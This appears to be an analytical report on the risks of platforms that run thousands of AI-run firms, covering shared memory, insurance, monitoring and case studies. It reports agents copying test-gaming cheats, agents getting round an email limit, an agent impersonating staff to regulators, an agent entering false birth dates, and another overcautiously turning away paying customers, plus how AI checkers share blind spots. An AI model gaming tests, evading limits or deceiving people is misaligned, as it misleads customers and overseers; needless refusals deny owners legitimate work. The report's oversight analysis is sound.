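If a platform writes one set of instructions for all its agents, a gap in them affects every firm. For a time, a fault in Polsia's software kept the unsubscribe button from appearing in some email programs, whichever Polsia firm sent the email.

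A single sentence can also change how agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade such tricks and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When the instructions also mentioned that code passing the tests would be labelled "accepted", 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. The second group, unlike the first, had teammates, but agents that worked alone in another experiment cheated only 7% of the time.

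The added sentence was accurate and didn't recommend cheating. A platform's author could easily write something similar, such as "a task is complete when the customer's payment goes through", without expecting agents to take it as permission to mislead the customer.

A shared memory can cause trouble even if no customer is trying to break a rule. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital employee who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent remembers this definition. Later, a colleague asks for the same count, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign of an error.

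The researchers wrote harmless instructions of this kind and let the agent save them. They then gave it related tasks from other users, choosing only tasks it completed correctly without the saved instructions. The instructions spoiled 57% to 71% of these later runs, depending on the data. A real shared memory would probably do less damage, because the researchers picked tasks that the instructions were likely to affect. They also used GPT-4o, an old model by then.

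Having another AI model clean each memory entry before it was saved helped unevenly. It cut the rate of spoiled tasks from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system, but only from 71% to 33% for one of two medical databases, where the memory also contained program code.

An owner who sells to other businesses might tell an agent to quote prices without sales tax. If the agent saved that as a general method, shops on the same platform that sell to the public could start quoting prices that are too low. Each owner would see only a few puzzling complaints and would not know that other firms had the same problem.

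### Agents that copy one another

Agents may also learn bad habits from each other's finished work. In Vaid's main experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. If the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the test. Cera's first response to the email problem had a similar weakness, since he blocked one method but left the memory in place, where agents could read about that method and others.

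Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats reached only 12%.

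Warnings worked much better when they came early. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after being warned about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted. A platform that discovers a harmful method should therefore remove it before agents see it succeed.

The habit didn't last long once the examples were gone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate without an earlier example. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. This suggests deleting Polsia's memory was the right response, although Vaid didn't test deletion directly.

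How far misconduct spreads also depends on the model. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, and Cera said that the agents that got round his email limit ran on Claude models. So a platform can't assume that one company's models will always resist misconduct.

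All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researchers planted the first cheat. It is unknown whether agents would copy a misleading advertisement as readily.

### Contaminated onions

Many outlets of a franchise can also fail at once, usually because of a supplier they share. In autumn 2024, 104 people in 14 American states fell ill with the same strain of E. coli. Thirty-four went to hospital and one died, according to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2024). The likely source was slivered onions that one supplier, Taylor Farms, had sent to McDonald's.

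*E. coli O157:H7/Onion (suspect)/Oct 2024 Executive Incident Summary* (Grant and Caulcrick-Grimes, 2025) describes how investigators traced the outbreak. On 15 October, health officials told the FDA, the US food regulator, about an unusual number of infections in and around Colorado. Genetic tests showed that the bacteria were closely related. Of the 81 patients who gave details of what they had eaten, 80 had been to McDonald's in the days before they fell ill, compared with 22% of people in an ordinary survey.

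Many patients had eaten a Quarter Pounder. McDonald's identified two ingredients that set it apart from the chain's other hamburgers, fresh beef and slivered onions. By 20 October the company had compared its supply records with where people had fallen ill and found that the area that received the onions closely matched. The next day it stopped selling onions from three distribution centres supplied by a Taylor Farms plant in Colorado Springs. It also paused sales of the beef in the affected states as a precaution. Taylor Farms recalled its onions on 22 October, and McDonald's later resumed selling slivered onions from a different supplier.

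Nobody found the outbreak strain in an onion, so the evidence against the onions comes from the interviews and delivery records. The response took only about a week, but it came too late for the known victims. Those who could date their meals had eaten them between 9 September and 19 October.

A restaurant inspector would probably not have prevented the outbreak, since a clean kitchen could still serve a contaminated onion. The outbreak affected Quarter Pounder sales at about 900 restaurants, Nation's Restaurant News reported. McDonald's sales at established US restaurants fell by 1.4% in the quarter of the outbreak, according to a transcript published by Fortune (2025), though the chain was already having a difficult year. The company then spent $100 million to win customers back, including $65 million for the franchises that had suffered most, ABC News reported in *McDonald's is investing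 $100 million to bring customers back*.

Polsia depends on suppliers at least as heavily. Cera said one startup hosts both the agents and the customers' web applications. If that startup went down, the firms' websites could disappear along with the agents that might have repaired them.

An outage is obvious, but a subtler fault, such as a new model that promises refunds the firm doesn't offer, would be harder to trace. McDonald's could trace the onions because it knew which restaurants had received them, and because restaurants elsewhere had not. A platform that gives every firm a new model on the same night has no unaffected firms for comparison. If it started with 744 of its 7,437 firms, and refund disputes doubled only among those, it would know to check the new model, and the other 6,693 firms would still have the old one.

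### Why insurers avoid shared losses

Insurance could cover harm that individual firms can't pay for, because thousands of owners could each contribute a little. It works well if the firms' losses are independent. Suppose each of the 7,437 firms has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $100 per firm a year. An insurer also needs a reserve for bad years, perhaps three standard deviations of the total loss.

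| | Cushion per firm with 7,437 firms | Cushion per firm with 74,370 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent losses (ρ = 0) | $35 | $11 |
| Correlated losses (ρ = 0.1) | $944 | $944 |

Signing up more firms makes each one cheaper to insure if their losses are independent, but makes almost no difference if the losses are correlated. The insurer can hold the cushion as capital instead of collecting $944 from each owner every year, but its investors will expect a return on that money. If every firm failed at once, claims would come to $74 million, and the insurer would have less than $8 million from premiums and the cushion together.

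A large insurer can spread this risk by also covering unrelated losses, such as house fires, or by paying other insurers to take a share. That might be enough for a single platform. But an insurer's other customers, from law firms to online shops, may use the same few AI models, so one faulty model could lead to claims from all of them.

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and so may cover it by default. The law firm Fenwick asks in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* whether this default coverage is over. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries to customers, and through policies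 for professional mistakes. Lucas wrote that most businesses hadn't checked what they were still covered for.

Erin Kenneally warned in 2025 that insurers might repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with ransomware. Kenneally now says that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) notes that Kenneally's company sells insurers the evidence to price AI risks. The company therefore benefits if insurers think they lack that evidence, but the trade press reports the same trend.

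Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. If a policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, a restaurant that used AI to write its menu could argue that a customer's allergic reaction arose in the kitchen rather than from the AI. An AI-run firm could rarely argue this, because AI agents do most of its work. Its owner could pay for general liability insurance and find that it covers almost nothing the firm does.

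Some insurers are adapting their policies instead. Cyber insurers had spent years defining what counts as a hack, and AI agents have reopened the question, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). For example, an agent could leak a customer list without an obvious break-in by using a password that its owner gave it.

Startups are also offering new kinds of cover. Harbor, a San Francisco company, plans to monitor every AI agent that a business runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Harbor would have a good reason to monitor carefully, since it would pay for the losses it failed to prevent. But even if it kept all of the $10 million it raised for claims, it could pay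 only 1,000 losses of $10,000 each.

An insurer could make a policy for a whole platform affordable by capping the total payout. A policy capped at $5 million would fully cover the roughly 74 losses of an average year. But if all 7,437 firms failed together, victims would receive about seven cents for each dollar they lost, and the platform may be the only company involved with enough money to cover the rest.

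### Repairing every firm at once

The great advantage of a shared system is that the platform can repair it for everyone. When Cera decided to delete the shared memory, he didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to act. If each firm had run its own software, some owners would have installed the repair weeks later, and others would never have installed it.

A bad repair spreads just as quickly. Cera said that Polsia's customer support is also AI, and that the tickets it creates lead to automatic fixes in the live product. Such a system could correct a fault overnight, but it could also introduce one into every firm before anyone noticed.

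Deleting the memory also destroyed any useful lessons it held. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could draw on other users' experience as well as their own user's. On web tasks, the share of steps they got right was 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points higher than for agents limited to their own user's experience. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience, as a new firm does.

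The system shared general methods but kept each user's preferences private. Average results got worse when agents could also see other users' preferences. This separation could prevent the mistake about "last year", but it wouldn't have stopped Polsia's email problem, because a way around a limit is a general method and would still be shared. To share memory safely, a platform would also have to check each method before other firms could use it.

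A platform could instead make its firms less alike by running them on different models. Suppose half of the 7,437 firms moved to a second, equally reliable model, and that failures had a correlation of 0.1 between firms on the same model and 0.05 between firms on different models. The standard deviation of monthly failures would fall from 234 to 203. But if the second model failed twice as often as the first, the standard deviation would rise from 234 to 245, and the average number of monthly failures would rise from 74 to 112.

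Research on real models also suggests that quality can matter more than variety. In another of Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, employers found the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Chen found that combining models rarely beats using the best one unless there is a reliable way to tell which model will be right on a given question.

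Supporting several models also takes work, because a platform has to test its instructions on each one. When Mixergy's host asked what customers complained about, Cera mentioned bugs and, in the same answer, Polsia's move away from running everything on Anthropic's models.

Using more than one model supplier helps most in a complete outage, since if firms were split evenly between two suppliers and one went down, half of them would keep working. A platform could get much of the same protection by running every firm on the best model and keeping a second one tested and ready, though the spare would help only after somebody noticed that the first was failing.

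## Whether central monitoring can keep up with thousands of firms

A platform should notice trouble sooner than a restaurant chain can, because its firms' emails, payments and code changes pass through systems it controls or can connect to.

Central monitoring still requires someone to check what the firms are doing. Polsia's own system sent the emails that got around its daily limit, but Cera told Mixergy that after he tightened the rules, he didn't really hear of a problem until people started complaining again. By then, Polsia had thousands of firms and one person running the platform.

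### What a platform can see and stop

A franchisor mostly finds out about bad conduct afterwards. A platform can often stop it first.

| | What a franchisor can usually do | What a platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to customers | Read complaints and send in mystery customers | Read every message, and hold a suspicious one before it goes out |
| Payments | Audit the sales that the unit reports | See each payment through its own system as it happens |
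| Changes to the product | Look for them on the next visit | Test each code change before release, and reverse it afterwards |
| Spending | Leave it to the franchisee | Cap what each agent can spend in a day |
| Risky acts | Write a rule in the manual | Make the agent wait until a person approves |
| A dangerous unit | Threaten to end the contract, then do so | Halt the firm's agents and website at once |

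Polsia seems to have several of these powers. *$30M for AISLOP*, a critique of the company, draws on 1,355 pieces of source code reconstructed from a file that Polsia had left on the public web. On its reading, an administrator can log in as an owner, run commands on the live database, and override or halt any firm. It also describes a system for grading the agents' runs, with a panel that measures how well the graders agree. It concludes that the graders are people, because "an agent doesn't need a panel to agree with itself", but they could be AI models, since researchers also measure agreement between different models that grade the same work. Even if people do the grading, the code doesn't show who they are or how many runs they check.

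Records kept for monitoring can also leak. The critic reports that anyone could download details of 16 firms that Polsia showcases, including each owner's name, the firm's balances, and the cost and timing of its agents' runs. In the same data, the public dashboard was marked as switched off. Such a mistake could do more damage to a platform that stores every customer's messages in one place than to a restaurant.

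Limits on each firm don't limit the total. Two sales emails a day is modest for one firm, but 7,437 firms could send 14,874. If each firm spent $10 a day on advertising, together they could spend $74,370 a day repeating the same false claim without any firm exceeding its budget. A platform therefore needs limits on the total as well, like Polsia's platform-wide limit on sales emails to any one person.

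Requiring approval makes sense for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, paying a new supplier or telling a customer how much of a supplement to take. But reviewing requests quickly becomes expensive. If each firm's agents take 20 consequential actions a day and 1% need approval, someone has to review almost 1,500 requests a day across the platform. The platform could pass them to the owners, but some owners don't even read the nightly email.

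Suspending a firm can harm its customers. If a platform halts all of a florist's agents over one suspicious email, couples who have paid for wedding flowers may get neither flowers nor a reply. A better response would be to stop only the firm's sales email and leave customer support running.

### Reviewing one action at a time

Suppose each of the 7,437 firms takes 20 consequential actions a day, for a total of 148,740, and 0.1% of these, or about 149, are harmful. An automatic filter that catches 90% of the harmful actions will flag 134. If it also gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, it will flag another 1,486. Reviewers then face about 1,620 alerts a day, of which only 8% are real. At five minutes each, the alerts take 135 hours to review, or a full day's work for 17 people.

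These rates are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter.

| Firms and filter | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Reviewers needed a day | Harmful actions the filter misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,437 firms; catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 1,620 | 8% | 17 | 15 |
| 7,437 firms; catches 99%, 1% false alarms | 1,633 | 9% | 17 | 1 or 2 |
| 7,437 firms; catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 282 | 47% | 3 | 15 |
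| 74,370 firms; catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 16,198 | 8% | 169 | 149 |

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on false alarms, so better agents would hardly reduce it. If only 0.01% of actions were harmful, the filter in the first row would still raise about 1,500 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real alert too.

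The work grows in proportion to the number of firms, but so does the subscription revenue. At $30 an hour, the 135 hours cost about $4,050 a day, or roughly $16 a month for each firm. A platform that charges $50 a month could pay for that by raising its price by a third or accepting a smaller margin. Central review of individual actions is therefore possible at almost any size, but not for a platform like Cera, which has no employees and wants to lower its price.

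Five minutes is also too low an estimate for some actions. A reviewer can read a sales email in less time, but may need an hour to find a security fault in a code change. A platform could save time by reviewing only the actions that could do serious damage and leaving the rest to the filter.

### Finding a fault that many firms share

A fault that many firms share is much cheaper to find, because an inspector doesn't need to see every firm that has it. If a fault is present in a fraction p of the firms and an inspector looks at n firms chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one case is

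1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of firms have a fault, a random sample of 59 firms has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The total number of firms has almost no effect on this chance, so a platform with 74,370 firms needs about the same sample size as one with 7,437.

| Share of firms with the fault | Firms to inspect if inspectors always recognise it | Firms to inspect if they recognise it half the time |
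|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If each inspection takes an hour, checking 59 firms every week would take one and a half full-time inspectors. Each inspection can check for many faults, from missing unsubscribe buttons to invented health claims. But a small random sample would probably miss a fault that occurs in only one firm. To have a 95% chance of including that firm, inspectors would have to check 95% of all firms.

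The calculation also assumes that inspectors will recognise a fault when they see it. If nobody realises that an advertisement breaks the law, inspecting all 7,437 firms won't help. Some faults also appear only at certain times. An agent might handle orders correctly all autumn but refuse lawful refunds in January.

Even with weekly inspections, hundreds of firms may have a fault for days before the next inspection. Trying each change on a few firms first limits the damage and makes the cause easier to trace. The platform should choose those firms at random, since volunteers may be more careful than other owners.

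The first group has to be large enough to learn from. Suppose 1% of firms normally have a serious failure in a month, and a new version of the agents doubles that. Among 74 firms, the expected number of failures rises from 0.7 to 1.5, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Among 744 firms, it rises from about 7 to 15, which should stand out after a month. After a week, though, the platform would expect three or four failures instead of two. A platform that changes its agents every few days can't wait long enough to detect a problem this rare.

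Trials on a few firms don't catch changes that the platform didn't make. An outside supplier may alter its AI model, or an agent may save a bad method in a shared memory. The platform could trial these changes too, for instance by letting only a few firms use a newly saved method at first.

A platform can also set up test firms with invented owners and customers. An ordinary firm may go months before someone asks its agent whether it is safe to take twice the recommended dose of a supplement, but a test customer can ask every night, and a wrong answer won't hurt anyone. A test owner can ask how to get around the email limit, which would have exposed Polsia's problem if anyone had tried it before a real owner did.

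The platform can also use test firms to measure how well its reviewers find faults. If it plants 50 known faults and the reviewers find 40, they are probably missing about a fifth of faults of that kind. This won't reveal faults that nobody thought to plant, and an agent might behave differently if it can tell that the customer is invented.

### When the checker misses the same things

Few platforms will hire 17 reviewers if a second AI model can read the alerts for less. Suppose a platform puts every action through two AI checks and stops it if either objects. Each check misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%, or one or two of the 149 harmful actions a day. If both have the same blind spots, they will miss the same 10%, or 15 a day, and the second check adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

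m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

Two AI checks are unlikely to be independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models grade 39 models' answers to exam questions. The graders had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

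The measure of resemblance compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full version of κ also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

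Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble other accurate models. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every grader. One grader from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger model from the Llama family right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

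Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The models are all old, and the study didn't test agents at work. The finding is also only a correlation, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to others without changing its abilities. Still, if a platform uses the same model to write its firms' emails and to check them, the model will probably rate the emails too highly.

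Several studies in 2026 tested whether a panel of different models avoids the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Even allowing for some questions being harder than others, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made mistakes independently. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent.

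Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. Cleverer ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The answer treated as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and the test deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable opinions.

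With a correlation of 0.39, the platform's two checks would together miss 4.5% of harmful actions, or about 7 a day. One check alone would miss 15 a day, and two independent checks would miss one or two. Kohli's sentences aren't business emails, so the correlation between a platform's checks could be higher or lower.

Buying the second check from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even ordinary language models and a different type of AI system built for grading tended to be wrong in the same places.

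A panel can still help if the platform sends disagreements to a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A platform that checks whether advertisements are legal may therefore benefit from having a person review any advertisement that even one model flags. This would also produce more false alarms. If two checks each give false alarms on a different 1% of harmless actions, the 1,620 daily alerts become about 3,100, and the platform needs 32 reviewers.

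Checking for disagreement between models cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that such an error changes the panel's average score without making the judges disagree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that looking for contradictions also fails when the shared error is self-consistent. If every model wrongly gives customers seven days to cancel when the law allows fourteen, the agents will write seven, the checkers will approve it, and the records will show no error.

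People also share blind spots, though Kohli's figures suggest they share fewer. For human annotators, the number of independent votes was between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same sets of questions. Some useful checks involve no judgement at all. A counter can block a firm's third sales email of the day however well it is written, and a lawyer's list of cancellation periods doesn't depend on an AI model's memory.

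### Letting customers' disputes raise the alarm

Card payments have a working system of this kind, which relies on customer complaints. Customers tell their bank when a charge was fraudulent or the goods never came. Each month, the card network Visa adds up these fraud reports and disputes for online payments and divides the total by the number of payments.

Visa sets limits for individual merchants and for the bank or payment company that handles their payments. Under the schedule Visa published in 2025, the merchant limit in the United States and several other regions fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026, and it applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 cases in a month. The bank or payment company has a stricter limit, which covers all its merchants together. Visa treats a combined rate of 0.5% as above standard and 0.7% as excessive, and can charge fees for each case.

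The second limit catches problems that are too small to notice at any one merchant. A payment company might have 10,000 small shops, each with 100 payments and one dispute a month. No shop comes near 1,500 cases, but together they have 10,000 disputes out of a million payments. That 1% rate puts the payment company over its limit, so it has to find out why.

A platform could apply the same test to its own firms. If 7,437 firms made one sale a month each, a limit of 0.7% would allow 52 disputes. The platform can't leave this to Visa, because a payment company such as Stripe handles so many merchants that 52 disputes, or even 500, would barely change its overall rate. The platform could also calculate the rate separately for firms that use a particular AI model or saved method, which would help it trace a shared fault.

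The system works without anyone having to recognise a bad advertisement, because customers who feel cheated report it. But it is slow, since cardholders often have about four months to dispute a payment. It also misses everyone who hasn't paid. Someone who gets an unwanted email has no payment to dispute, and someone who follows bad advice may never connect it with what happened next. To cover those people, a platform would also need to count spam reports, unsubscribe requests and messages to a complaints address, for example.

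### How supervised AI-run businesses have done

So far, companies have mostly tested AI-run businesses with far more supervision per firm than a platform overseeing thousands could provide. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment Project Vend, its model Claude ran a small vending machine in the company's office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that in the first phase Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and lost money within a month. Claude also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

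For the second phase, Anthropic used better models and tools and added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. The office business improved substantially, but Anthropic reported that the CEO approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When journalists at the Wall Street Journal got a machine, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick the machine, yet new customers quickly found remaining weaknesses. A platform's trial on a few friendly firms could likewise make its system look safer than it is.

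Andon Labs, which set up the vending machines with Anthropic, says the best models could run one at a profit by the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of its announcement. The company then opened two larger businesses. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manages one of them, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. The shop started with $100,000 in April 2026 and had $60,000 left in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on a local reporter's visit. The reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, and a clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

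Supervision mattered most when Luna dealt with its staff. The workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). They had reason to check, because Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

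Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, took in about 44,000 kronor ($4,659) in its first two weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators during that time. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026), 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas could see the eggs and tomatoes, and they put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. But an email to a regulator wouldn't show up in the sales figures, and the baristas would see it only if somebody showed it to them.

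By November, the café's sales had fallen to fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

Skyfall AI's results are better, with one of its three firms more than doubling its monthly revenue. But Skyfall bought businesses that already had customers, whereas Polsia's firms start with none. Stanciuc adds that Skyfall planned in July to double a firm's revenue within six months, so one of the three has beaten the target so far. Skyfall also has a human owner approving the most important decisions at only three firms. If one person could do that for ten firms, a platform the size of Polsia would need 744 people.

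Agents left alone have done worse, though the evidence is limited. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a single trial in which an agent got an existing phone app, some money and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours it had lost $447 and earned no new revenue. According to the company's headline, it also lied and spammed.

The closest test to a platform's situation came in December 2026, when Andon Labs had three leading AI models each run five new online businesses, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of the AI. The test lasted only 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence of whether such firms could succeed given more time. The rules banned emails to strangers and required easy refunds (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real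 Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

Firms that ran on the same model tended to behave alike. None of the five businesses run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made a sale. Astra read the rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent. It twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. An inspector who sampled a couple of Neon's firms and looked at them closely might have learned what to look for in the others.

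Astra's caution would take a lot of staff time on a large platform. Faisal reports that it asked for human help 21 times across five firms in just over three days, or about 1.3 times per firm per day. At that rate, 7,437 firms would make about 9,700 requests a day, six times as many as the 1,620 alerts in the earlier example. Answering them at five minutes each would take about 100 people. Firms probably ask for less help once their accounts are open. Neon avoided many such requests by completing the tasks itself, but those tasks included the forms with the false birth dates.
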